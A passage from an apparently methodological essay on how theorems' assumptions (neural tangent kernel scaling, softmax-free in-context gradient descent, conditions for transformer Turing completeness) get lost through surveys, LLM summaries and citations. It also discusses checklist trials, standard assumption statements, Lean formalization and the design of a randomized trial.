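where $w_r$ and $a_r$ are a neuron's input and output weights and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt M$ gives the kernel scaling, and $\alpha=1$ gives the one that allows feature learning. The survey therefore keeps the square-root scaling. It also cites Yang and Hu's more general result for deep networks.

Readers who stop at the introduction of Suh and Cheng's survey learn less about width than those who reach the later section on the kernel. In the introduction, they write that networks with "large enough width" behave similarly to kernel methods, which a reader might take to mean any big network. The later section describes the infinite limit and gives the width that one proof about training requires. That width grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples, so doubling the data multiplies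 it by at least 64.

The survey also compares the two scalings in a table, which a reader in a hurry would probably check first. For the kernel theory, the table lists the requirement that the weights stay close to their starting values, but in the theorem this closeness is a result of the width and the scaling. An author who copied the requirement would therefore lose the two assumptions that produce it. The requirement is still useful in practice because researchers can measure how far a trained network's weights have moved.

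Suh and Cheng give in-context gradient descent much less space. They report that von Oswald and colleagues and another group trained transformers on random linear functions, found that the models' predictions mimic one step of gradient descent, and constructed transformers that perform such a step. Suh and Cheng therefore include the training task and the fact that the theorem is a construction, but they omit the condition that the attention has no softmax.

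The survey mentions attention without softmax in the next few sentences, but as a limitation of a different paper, so a reader would probably infer that von Oswald and colleagues had no such limitation. The survey also refers readers to the original 2017 paper for the definition of a transformer, and that architecture uses softmax. By omitting the assumption, the survey credits von Oswald and colleagues with a construction for a kind of attention that theirs doesn't cover.

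| Theorem | Assumption | Where Suh and Cheng state it |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel | Infinite width | Text, but only "large enough" in the introduction |
| | Square-root scaling | Text |
| | Fully connected network, gradient descent | Text |
| | Fixed depth and training time | Nowhere in the account of the theorem |
| In-context gradient descent | No softmax | Nowhere for von Oswald and colleagues |
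| | Each token joins an input to its answer | Nowhere |
| | Test token left out, or starting weights near zero | Nowhere |
| | Specially chosen weights, or training on linear regression | Text |

Leaving out training time probably does little harm, because the survey concentrates on squared-error loss and bounds how far the weights move, however long training lasts. Leaving out depth could mislead someone whose network is about as deep as it is wide.

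Suh and Cheng also mention the two theorems whose misreadings Ismailov collected. They state universal approximation for continuous functions on the whole space, although the theorem requires a closed and bounded set. For example, a finite network with sigmoid activations (S-shaped functions that level off at both ends) has bounded output, so its error in approximating $x^2$ over the whole real line is unbounded. They state the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem for "continuous and smooth functions on the bounded domain", but the theorem doesn't require smoothness, and it does require the domain to be closed.

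*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* is another broad survey that links neural networks to gradient descent. Its examples concern recurrent and looped models, so coders would need separate assumption lists for those theorems. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, which signal assumptions vaguely, play a role similar to a survey's for Turing completeness.

These cases are too few to show how often surveys drop assumptions. They suggest that a survey may keep more assumptions for the theorems it gives more space, which an audit could test. Suh and Cheng, for example, give the kernel its own section but cover von Oswald and colleagues in a couple of sentences. A regression that estimates a single retention rate for surveys would hide such a difference.

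### Tracing an assumption through a survey

To find out whether surveys influence later authors, an auditor has to follow an assumption from the theorem to a survey and then to the papers that cite the survey. For one theorem and one assumption, the steps are:

1. Find every survey that reports the theorem, and code whether it states the assumption.
2. Collect later papers that report the theorem and cite one of these surveys, whether or not they also cite the original. Set aside papers that cite both a survey that kept the assumption and one that dropped it.
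3. Pair each paper that cites a survey that kept the assumption with one from the same year and field that cites a survey that dropped it.
4. Have coders who don't know which survey each paper cites record whether it states the assumption.

The auditor should match papers on year, because an assumption's standing can change, as happened with fixed precision in 2025, and on field, because theorists probably state more assumptions than engineers do, regardless of what they have read. For Turing completeness, the auditor should also match papers on which version of the original they cite, since only the 2021 abstract mentions hard attention.

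Suppose there are 150 pairs of papers (all numbers are invented). In each pair, the first paper cites a survey that kept the assumption and the second cites one that dropped it. The first paper states the assumption in 72 pairs (48%) and the second in 45 (30%). Only the first states it in 47 pairs, and only the second in 20. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 28.

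That interval is too narrow if many of the papers cite the same few surveys. With only five surveys, one of them might have unusual readers, and collecting more papers that cite it wouldn't help.

A larger problem is that careful authors may choose careful surveys. Suppose surveys have no influence at all. Careful authors state the assumption 60% of the time and other authors 20% of the time, whatever they read. If careful authors make up 70% of those who cite the better surveys and 25% of those who cite the worse ones, the expected retention rates are

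$$0.70\times0.60+0.30\times0.20=0.48\quad\text{and}\quad0.25\times0.60+0.75\times0.20=0.30.$$

The 48% and 30% are the same figures as before, so the choice of survey could explain the whole difference between them. Matching on year and field doesn't remove this problem, which also affects the study that found a 0.06-point drop in fidelity scores when authors cited an intermediary.

Comparing several assumptions can help show whether an author relied on a survey. A careful author should tend to mention all of them, while an author who relies on a survey should mention only those the survey includes. For instance, authors who learned both theorems from Suh and Cheng should often mention the square-root scaling of the kernel but not the missing softmax in the work of von Oswald and colleagues. The auditor would have to check that this combination is less common among authors who cite other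 surveys, because one assumption may be better known than the other.

Revised surveys provide another test. If a new version adds an assumption, and papers that cite the survey then begin to state it while similar papers that cite other surveys don't, it is more likely that the survey influenced them. The strongest test would be an experiment in which researchers read a survey passage, randomly chosen to include or omit the assumption, and then write a sentence reporting the theorem. This would show whether a survey can influence authors, but perhaps not how much it does when they have weeks to write and can look things up.

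#### Copied wording

Shared wording can show which source an author used. The best evidence is an unusual phrase or mistake that appears in the survey and the later paper but not in the original. If a paper that cites Suh and Cheng's survey also states the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem for "continuous and smooth functions on the bounded domain", its author may well have taken the phrase from the survey. But both could have copied it from a third source, such as the paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, so the auditor should also search for the phrase in papers published before the survey.

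Ordinary phrases are much weaker evidence. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers "with hard attention are Turing complete" and, in the same section, refers readers to Strobl and colleagues for a fuller survey. The sentence mentions hard attention but leaves out the assumption about precision. The omission could come from the survey, but the paper also cites the 2021 version of the theorem, whose abstract likewise mentions hard attention but not precision. The wording therefore doesn't show which of the two it came from, if either.

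Copied wording is also better for tracing added or distorted conditions to a survey than for tracing missing ones, because an omission leaves no words to compare. An unusual phrase shared with a survey shows that a paper's author probably used the survey, but even if both texts omit the same assumption, the author could have dropped it independently.

### Summaries written by language models

Readers can now ask a language model to summarise a paper instead of looking for a survey. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

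Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all the models tested date from April 2025 or earlier, so the percentages and the trend may not hold for current models. The results also concern scientific summaries in general, and a model that turns "these patients improved" into "patients improve" might still keep "linear attention" when it summarises a theorem.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature setting so that a model outputs its most likely words more often. This should help if the model drops qualifiers at random. If its most likely sentence is too general, a lower temperature would only make it produce that sentence more consistently.

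Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied models that search the web and cite what they find. From 26 March to 9 April 2026, they put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to ten models:

- GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5
- Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning
- Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro

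Another model, GPT-4o mini, then compared 761,495 citations with the pages they cited. It classified 61.2% as "supported", 7.1% as "amplified", 1.1% as "contradicted", 6.1% as "misattributed" and 24.5% as "fabricated". "Amplified" means that the source contains the claim but the answer states it with more certainty or more generally, for instance by removing "may" or "in some cases".

The study's main figure, a fidelity failure rate of 30.6%, counts only misattributed and fabricated citations, so it does not measure how often qualifiers are lost. A closer measure is the share of amplified citations among those rated either supported or amplified, which is about 10%.

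Even that 10% is only a rough measure of qualifier loss. The "amplified" category also includes answers that add a step or a number that changes the meaning, which would make the figure too high. But it could also be too low, because GPT-4o mini was instructed to prefer "supported" when a summary only leaves out details, and it might treat "linear" as a detail.

Seo and colleagues had three people label 200 citations. GPT-4o mini's labels agreed well with the majority labels (a kappa of 0.86), but only 20 of the 200 citations came from the "amplified" category. As a hypothetical example, if the model wrongly marked 3% of the supported citations as amplified, those errors would make up about a quarter of the category.

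The sample also differs greatly from the literature on theorems. Only 8.8% of the citations were to research papers, and Seo and colleagues excluded the mathematics site. PDFs and office documents made up 26% of the addresses their program failed to retrieve, so these failures probably removed many research papers.

A language model is harder to trace than a survey because it may not appear in the reference list. An author could ask one whether transformers are Turing complete, copy its answer and cite only Pérez and colleagues. The tracing design would then record that the author went straight to the original.

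Language models are easier to experiment on, though. An auditor could give one a survey passage with or without a particular assumption, ask it to report the theorem, and repeat this hundreds of times. Because the auditor chooses the passage, careful authors' preference for careful surveys can't affect the result. The model might supply a missing assumption from its training data, which the auditor could measure by asking the same question without any passage.

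## Whether checklists and standard statements of assumptions reduce the loss

An assumption can go missing when a theorem's author leaves it out of the abstract, when a citing author leaves it out of a sentence, or when a reviewer lets that sentence through. Conferences and journals could act at any of these points. Several have given checklists to authors or reviewers, but the trials described below measured how completely papers report their own work, not how accurately they cite. There seem to be no trials of standard statements of a theorem's assumptions, though there is a reasonable argument for using them.

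### What the NeurIPS checklist covers

NeurIPS rejects any submission that lacks its checklist of sixteen questions. One question is whether, for each theoretical result, the paper provides "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof." Under the guidelines, the statement of each theorem should give or reference all its assumptions.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) answers "yes" to the checklist question. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which evaluates proofs written by language models, answers "N/A" because it has no theoretical results. Both papers contain the same guidelines, under which "N/A" is the right answer for any paper without theorems of its own, even one that states in its introduction that transformers are Turing complete and gives no conditions.

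The NeurIPS (2022) guidelines already asked for the assumptions of "all theoretical results", but the rule about "N/A" shows that this doesn't include results a paper cites. The only guideline that mentions theorems from elsewhere requires authors to properly reference those that a proof relies on, which they can do without stating any assumptions.

Two other checklist questions could help in the cited paper itself. Under one, authors should state their contributions in the abstract and introduction, "along with any important assumptions and limitations". The 2019 abstract by Pérez and colleagues, which predates the checklist, would probably not have met this standard. Under the question on limitations, authors should discuss how robust their results are when strong assumptions fail. A good answer would include much of the information in an assumption list about each assumption.

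NeurIPS (2026) similarly tells reviewers of theory papers to judge whether a submission's assumptions are appropriate and whether it separates its own contributions from earlier work. A reviewer could do both without looking at how the submission describes an earlier theorem.

The conference could easily add a question, such as "When the paper relies on a theorem proved elsewhere, does it state the assumptions its claim needs?" The trials give some idea of the effect this would have.

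### Asking authors

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested ARRIVE, a checklist of what a paper on animal experiments should report. From March to June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* to two groups. For 845 manuscripts, the journal asked the authors to complete the checklist and give the page number for each item. The other 844 went through the usual process. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

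The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the control group. Two trained readers scored each paper without knowing its group, and a third settled disagreements. No paper reported every relevant item. The median paper reported 39.5% of them in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group. After correction for testing 38 items, only the reporting of the animals' living conditions, such as light, temperature and food, was clearly better in the checklist group. These conditions were described in 74.1% of the checklist papers and 52.1% of the control papers.

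The checklist may have done a little more than that. The checklist group scored higher on 29 of the 38 items, lower on 6 and the same on 3. Most of the differences were a few percentage points, and Hair and colleagues had planned the trial to detect rises of about 20 points in a single item. A small general improvement would probably look like this, with differences too small for the trial to confirm item by item. In an exploratory comparison, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group reported whether the researchers had assigned animals to treatments at random, against 29.1% in the control group.

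Living conditions are unusually easy to report because researchers know the temperature of their animal house and can add it in a minute. They can't honestly add a sample size calculation that they never did. An author can also add a theorem's assumption at any time, but only if they know it. Someone who has read only the abstract by Pérez and colleagues won't know that the proof needs unlimited intermediate steps, and a question on a form won't provide that information. A checklist question would therefore probably work better if the form also listed the assumptions.

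Hair and colleagues also mention that after ten *Nature* journals began to require a checklist when authors first revised a manuscript, reporting improved more there than at comparable journals. That comparison wasn't randomized, so the journals may have differed in other ways.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a language model deployed at NeurIPS 2024 to help authors with the conference's checklist. Such an assistant could make the answers more accurate, but authors could find it useful without the published papers improving. Even a perfect assistant would have helped only with the questions on the checklist, none of which is about the assumptions of cited theorems.

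### Asking reviewers

In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) ran a randomized trial of two interventions, adding a statistician as an extra reviewer and having the journal suggest reporting checklists to the ordinary reviewers. Each manuscript received one intervention, both or neither. The improvement in reporting came from the statisticians.

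The evidence on the checklists is less clear. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled this trial with another by the same group, totaling 152 manuscripts. Final manuscripts were better by 0.19 standard deviations when reviewers had a checklist, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.61. The paper's conclusion that checklists had no effect is too strong, because the interval also includes a moderate benefit.

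Two larger trials found no clear benefit from reminding peer reviewers of checklist items. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, had journals email reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items and ask them to check each one. In a trial of 243 published reports of clinical trials, the average paper adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it (95% interval for the difference, −2.6 to 8.0 points). In a second trial, of 178 published protocols (plans for clinical trials), the figures were 46.1% and 45.6% (−5.2 to 6.3 points). A reminder could still improve reporting by a few points, but probably not by ten.

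Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers already have too much to do and may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Both explanations would also apply to theorems. A reviewer of a paper about software agents, for example, has little reason to know what the Turing completeness proof assumes.

By contrast, Speich and colleagues report strong improvements in two randomized trials where an additional expert persistently checked manuscripts against the guidelines. One was a later trial by Cobo's group. The other, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, began with only 24 manuscripts, of which 18 reached the revision stage. The researchers had excluded manuscripts whose authors hadn't supplied a completed checklist, so the improvement came on top of whatever the authors' own checklists had achieved.

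The checker may not need to be a senior researcher. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained early-career researchers using an online tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual review. The study measured detection, so it doesn't show that the papers would have improved. For theorems, a similar checker could do the first pass of the coding, because that pass takes little mathematical knowledge.

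None of these trials measured citation accuracy. The plenary talk titles in the Peer Review Congress's programme, *Tenth International Congress on Peer Review and Scientific Publication* (2025), do not describe a trial that did, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest is RetractoBot, a randomized trial that notified authors that they had cited a retracted article and tracked later citations of retracted articles. It did not measure how authors described the papers they cited. An auditor could use the same method by writing to authors who had omitted an assumption and coding their next papers.

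The history of medical reporting guidelines doesn't settle the question either. Guidelines for clinical trials date from 1994, and the accuracy of medical quotations has not detectably improved since then. But the guidelines mostly concern what authors say about their own studies, so one wouldn't expect them to have improved citations.

### A sentence to copy

A standard statement is a fixed sentence containing the assumptions a citing author needs. It is placed beside the theorem and preferably also in the abstract. Citing authors could copy it instead of writing their own summary. The example wordings below don't come from the papers.

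| Theorem | Possible standard statement |
|---|---|
| Attention is an RNN | A causally masked attention layer whose similarity function has a finite feature map computes the same outputs as an RNN with a state of fixed size. |
| Attention performs a gradient step | If each example token joins an input to its answer, there are weights with which an attention layer without softmax, attending only to the examples, performs one gradient step on a linear model's squared error. |
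| Training is kernel gradient descent | As the width of a randomly initialized, fully connected network with square-root scaling goes to infinity, at fixed depth and training time, gradient descent becomes kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel. |
| Transformers simulate Turing machines | For every Turing machine, there is a transformer with hard attention, position codes and arbitrary precision that imitates it, given unlimited intermediate steps. |

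The standard statements leave out conditions that matter little, such as a smooth activation function, but they are still long, and an author with half a line to spare will probably not use them. A shorter version could keep the most important assumptions, for example "hard-attention transformers with unlimited precision and steps are Turing complete". This is only six words longer than "transformers are Turing complete", and it omits positional encodings, which most transformers have anyway.

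Authors may already copy from abstracts, as perhaps happened in the paper on rule-based chatbots. If copying helps explain how qualifiers disappear, it could also preserve them when the abstract includes a sentence stating the assumptions. One example can't show how often authors copy, but the mechanism is plausible, and the theorem's author could add the sentence with very little effort.

Copying a standard statement would also spread any mistake in it. The corrected statement in the slides by Chiang and colleagues does not mention precision, and if everyone had adopted it, that omission would now be standard. A second specialist should check each statement before publication, as with an assumption list.

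A sentence that reports what Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 remains correct even if later proofs need fewer assumptions. Only the list of assumptions, which carries a date, has to be updated.

### Statements that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof, so an assumption that the proof uses can't stay unstated. Here is a theorem saying that a number divided by itself is 1:

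```
theorem ratio (x : ℝ) (h : x ≠ 0) : x / x = 1 := div_self h
```

The part labelled `h` is the assumption that *x* isn't zero. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so without `h` the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it.

But Lean can't tell whether a statement means what its author intended. It would also accept this one:

```
theorem ratio' (x : ℝ) (h : x / x = 1) : x / x = 1 := h
```

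This version assumes its own conclusion. The proof is correct, and the theorem is worthless.

Both the benefit and the danger appear in real papers. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, used language-model agents to translate 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean. The agents first list a paper's definitions, assumptions and results, record which depend on which, and attach any assumption made for a whole section to each result it affects. One agent then writes a result in Lean, another compares it with the paper, and a third repairs any mismatch. Other agents then search for a proof, and may add an assumption only if repeated attempts fail and the proof-planning agent identifies the assumption as missing.

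In one case, this procedure restored assumptions that the original paper had used but not listed. In 2003, Moudafi and Oliny published a theorem that a certain step-by-step method converges to a solution. The Lean version includes two conditions missing from the published statement: a solution exists, and the distance between successive steps shrinks to zero. The published proof begins by choosing a solution and later uses the shrinking distance "by hypothesis". Copying the published theorem word for word would have lost both conditions. Bai and colleagues don't establish whether the distance condition follows from the others, so an assumption list should mark that question as open.

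In another case, the agents added unnecessary assumptions. In a 2023 paper, Adly and Attouch proved, roughly, that a moving point never speeds up and that its speed eventually falls faster than 1/*t*. In the Lean version, the agents assumed, among other things, that the velocity tends to zero. Adly and Attouch prove this in their paper, and it follows from the theorem's conclusion, so the agents assumed part of what they were supposed to prove. A citing author who trusted the Lean version would describe the theorem as weaker than it is. The human reviewers removed these assumptions, though their repaired version explicitly requires some smoothness.

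The Lean version of a remark from a third paper was much like `ratio'`, with the same property as both an assumption and the conclusion. It passed Lean's check and the agents' comparison with the source.

Four experts reviewed the output, two per paper. Bai and colleagues report that 473 of 494 items (95.7%) were faithful to the source. (The rows of their results table add up to 473 of 497, which would make 24 unfaithful items instead of 21.) Thirteen papers had no unfaithful items, but in one paper the reviewers rejected 6 of 24. All the rejected items had passed Lean's check. The figures cover every kind of mismatch, so they don't show how often the agents added or dropped an assumption.

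Theorems about neural networks may be harder to formalize. Bai and colleagues relied on a library of 48,005 lines of Lean for the background mathematics, and someone would have to build a similar library for transformers or infinitely wide networks.

Definitions can also hide the assumptions of a constructive theorem. In Lean, the theorem by Pérez and colleagues could read "for every Turing machine, there is a transformer that accepts the same strings", with no assumptions listed. The definition of "transformer" would include arbitrary precision, hard attention and position codes, and the definition of "accepts" would allow unlimited steps. A reader who looked only at the theorem would learn no more than from the loosest citation. Making each assumption a parameter would fix this, because the theorem would then have to specify, for example, which numbers the transformer uses.

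#### If nobody reads it

One objection is that a formal statement helps only those who read it, and authors who skip a theorem's definitions in English are unlikely to study them in Lean. The length of formal versions supports this, since one 23-page paper became 15,639 lines of Lean.

The best reply is that citing authors don't have to read any of the 15,639 lines. The person who writes the standard statement, the specialist who checks it and whoever compiles the assumption list need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. Most of the other lines are proofs, which they can skip. Bai and colleagues also translated their corrected statements back into ordinary language, which is the form a citing author would use.

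Formalizing a theorem in Lean answers this objection only in part. It can make the standard English statement more accurate, but it won't affect citations if citing authors ignore that statement.

### A trial that would answer the question

The simplest trial would randomize papers that a conference has already accepted, in the weeks before their final versions are due. NeurIPS has authors submit the checklist again with the final version, so a further request at that stage would fit its procedure. Randomizing before acceptance would waste most of the effort on papers that are later rejected. Hair and colleagues randomized 1,689 submissions to get 672 papers. With an acceptance rate of about 25%, a trial that needs 160 accepted papers per group would have to randomize about 640 submissions per group.

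The organizers would search the accepted papers for citations of several theorems that have assumption lists and keep the papers that report one of those theorems. They would then randomly assign each paper to one of two groups. Authors in the intervention group would receive the standard statement of the theorem's assumptions, their own citing sentence, and a request to compare the two, while authors in the control group would receive the usual instructions. Papers that share an author should go into the same group, because a message about one could influence the other.

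Two trained coders would assign the codes described earlier to the final versions, without knowing which group a paper was in. Only an assumption coded as stated would count, so adding "under certain conditions" wouldn't improve the result. The organizers should choose one assumption per theorem in advance as the main outcome. Hair and colleagues removed checklists, and any mention of submitting one, from papers before scoring them. Here a sentence copied from a standard statement could reveal a paper's group, so the coders shouldn't see those statements or know what the intervention was. Specialists could later judge whether the remaining omissions do harm.

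Some authors may respond by deleting the citing sentence. Excluding their papers would probably make the retention rate in the intervention group look too high, because authors who delete the sentence are likely to be those who had left out an assumption. The trial should therefore also report the share of all randomized papers that still make the claim without the assumption.

#### How many sentences

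Suppose the message raises the retention rate from $p_1$ = 30% to $p_2$ = 45%. (Both figures are invented.) For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx160$$

citing sentences, if each comes from a different paper.

If each paper contributes three sentences with a correlation of 0.3, the number of sentences needed rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6, to about 255, but these come from only 85 papers. Coding every sentence takes more work but needs about half as many papers, which would matter for a theorem that few papers cite.

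The table shows how the numbers change under other assumptions, with one sentence per paper except where it says otherwise.

| Design | Sentences per group | Papers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 30% to 45% | 160 | 160 |
| Same, with three sentences per paper | 255 | 85 |
| Same, with two interventions, each compared with the control group at the 2.5% level | 195 | 195 |
| Same, with a language model as the only coder | 290 | 290 |
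| Rise from 30% to 38% | 550 | 550 |

The row for a language model uses the invented error rates from the earlier example (a catch rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%), so a 15-point rise appears as about 11 points. The last row may be the most realistic for a message that nobody follows up, given the small effects of reminders on reviewers. A trial with two interventions could add a group in which an editor keeps asking until the authors state the assumption or explain why they don't need it. The medical trials suggest that this group would improve most.

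The trial could be much smaller if the organizers have time to code the accepted versions first and randomize only papers that omit the assumption. A rise from 30% to 45% overall means that about a fifth of those papers add it. If 2% would have added it anyway (another invented figure), roughly 40 papers per group would be enough. This design would miss any harm to papers that already had the assumption, but authors are unlikely to delete it because of a message that contains it.

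Testing a standard statement in the theorem's own abstract would be much harder, because the organizers would have to randomize theorems and wait years for the citations. With 20 citations per theorem and the same correlation of 0.3 between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 6.7, to about 1,070 citations of 54 theorems in each group. A trial on citing authors is therefore the better place to start, and it would show whether authors use a standard statement when they are given one.
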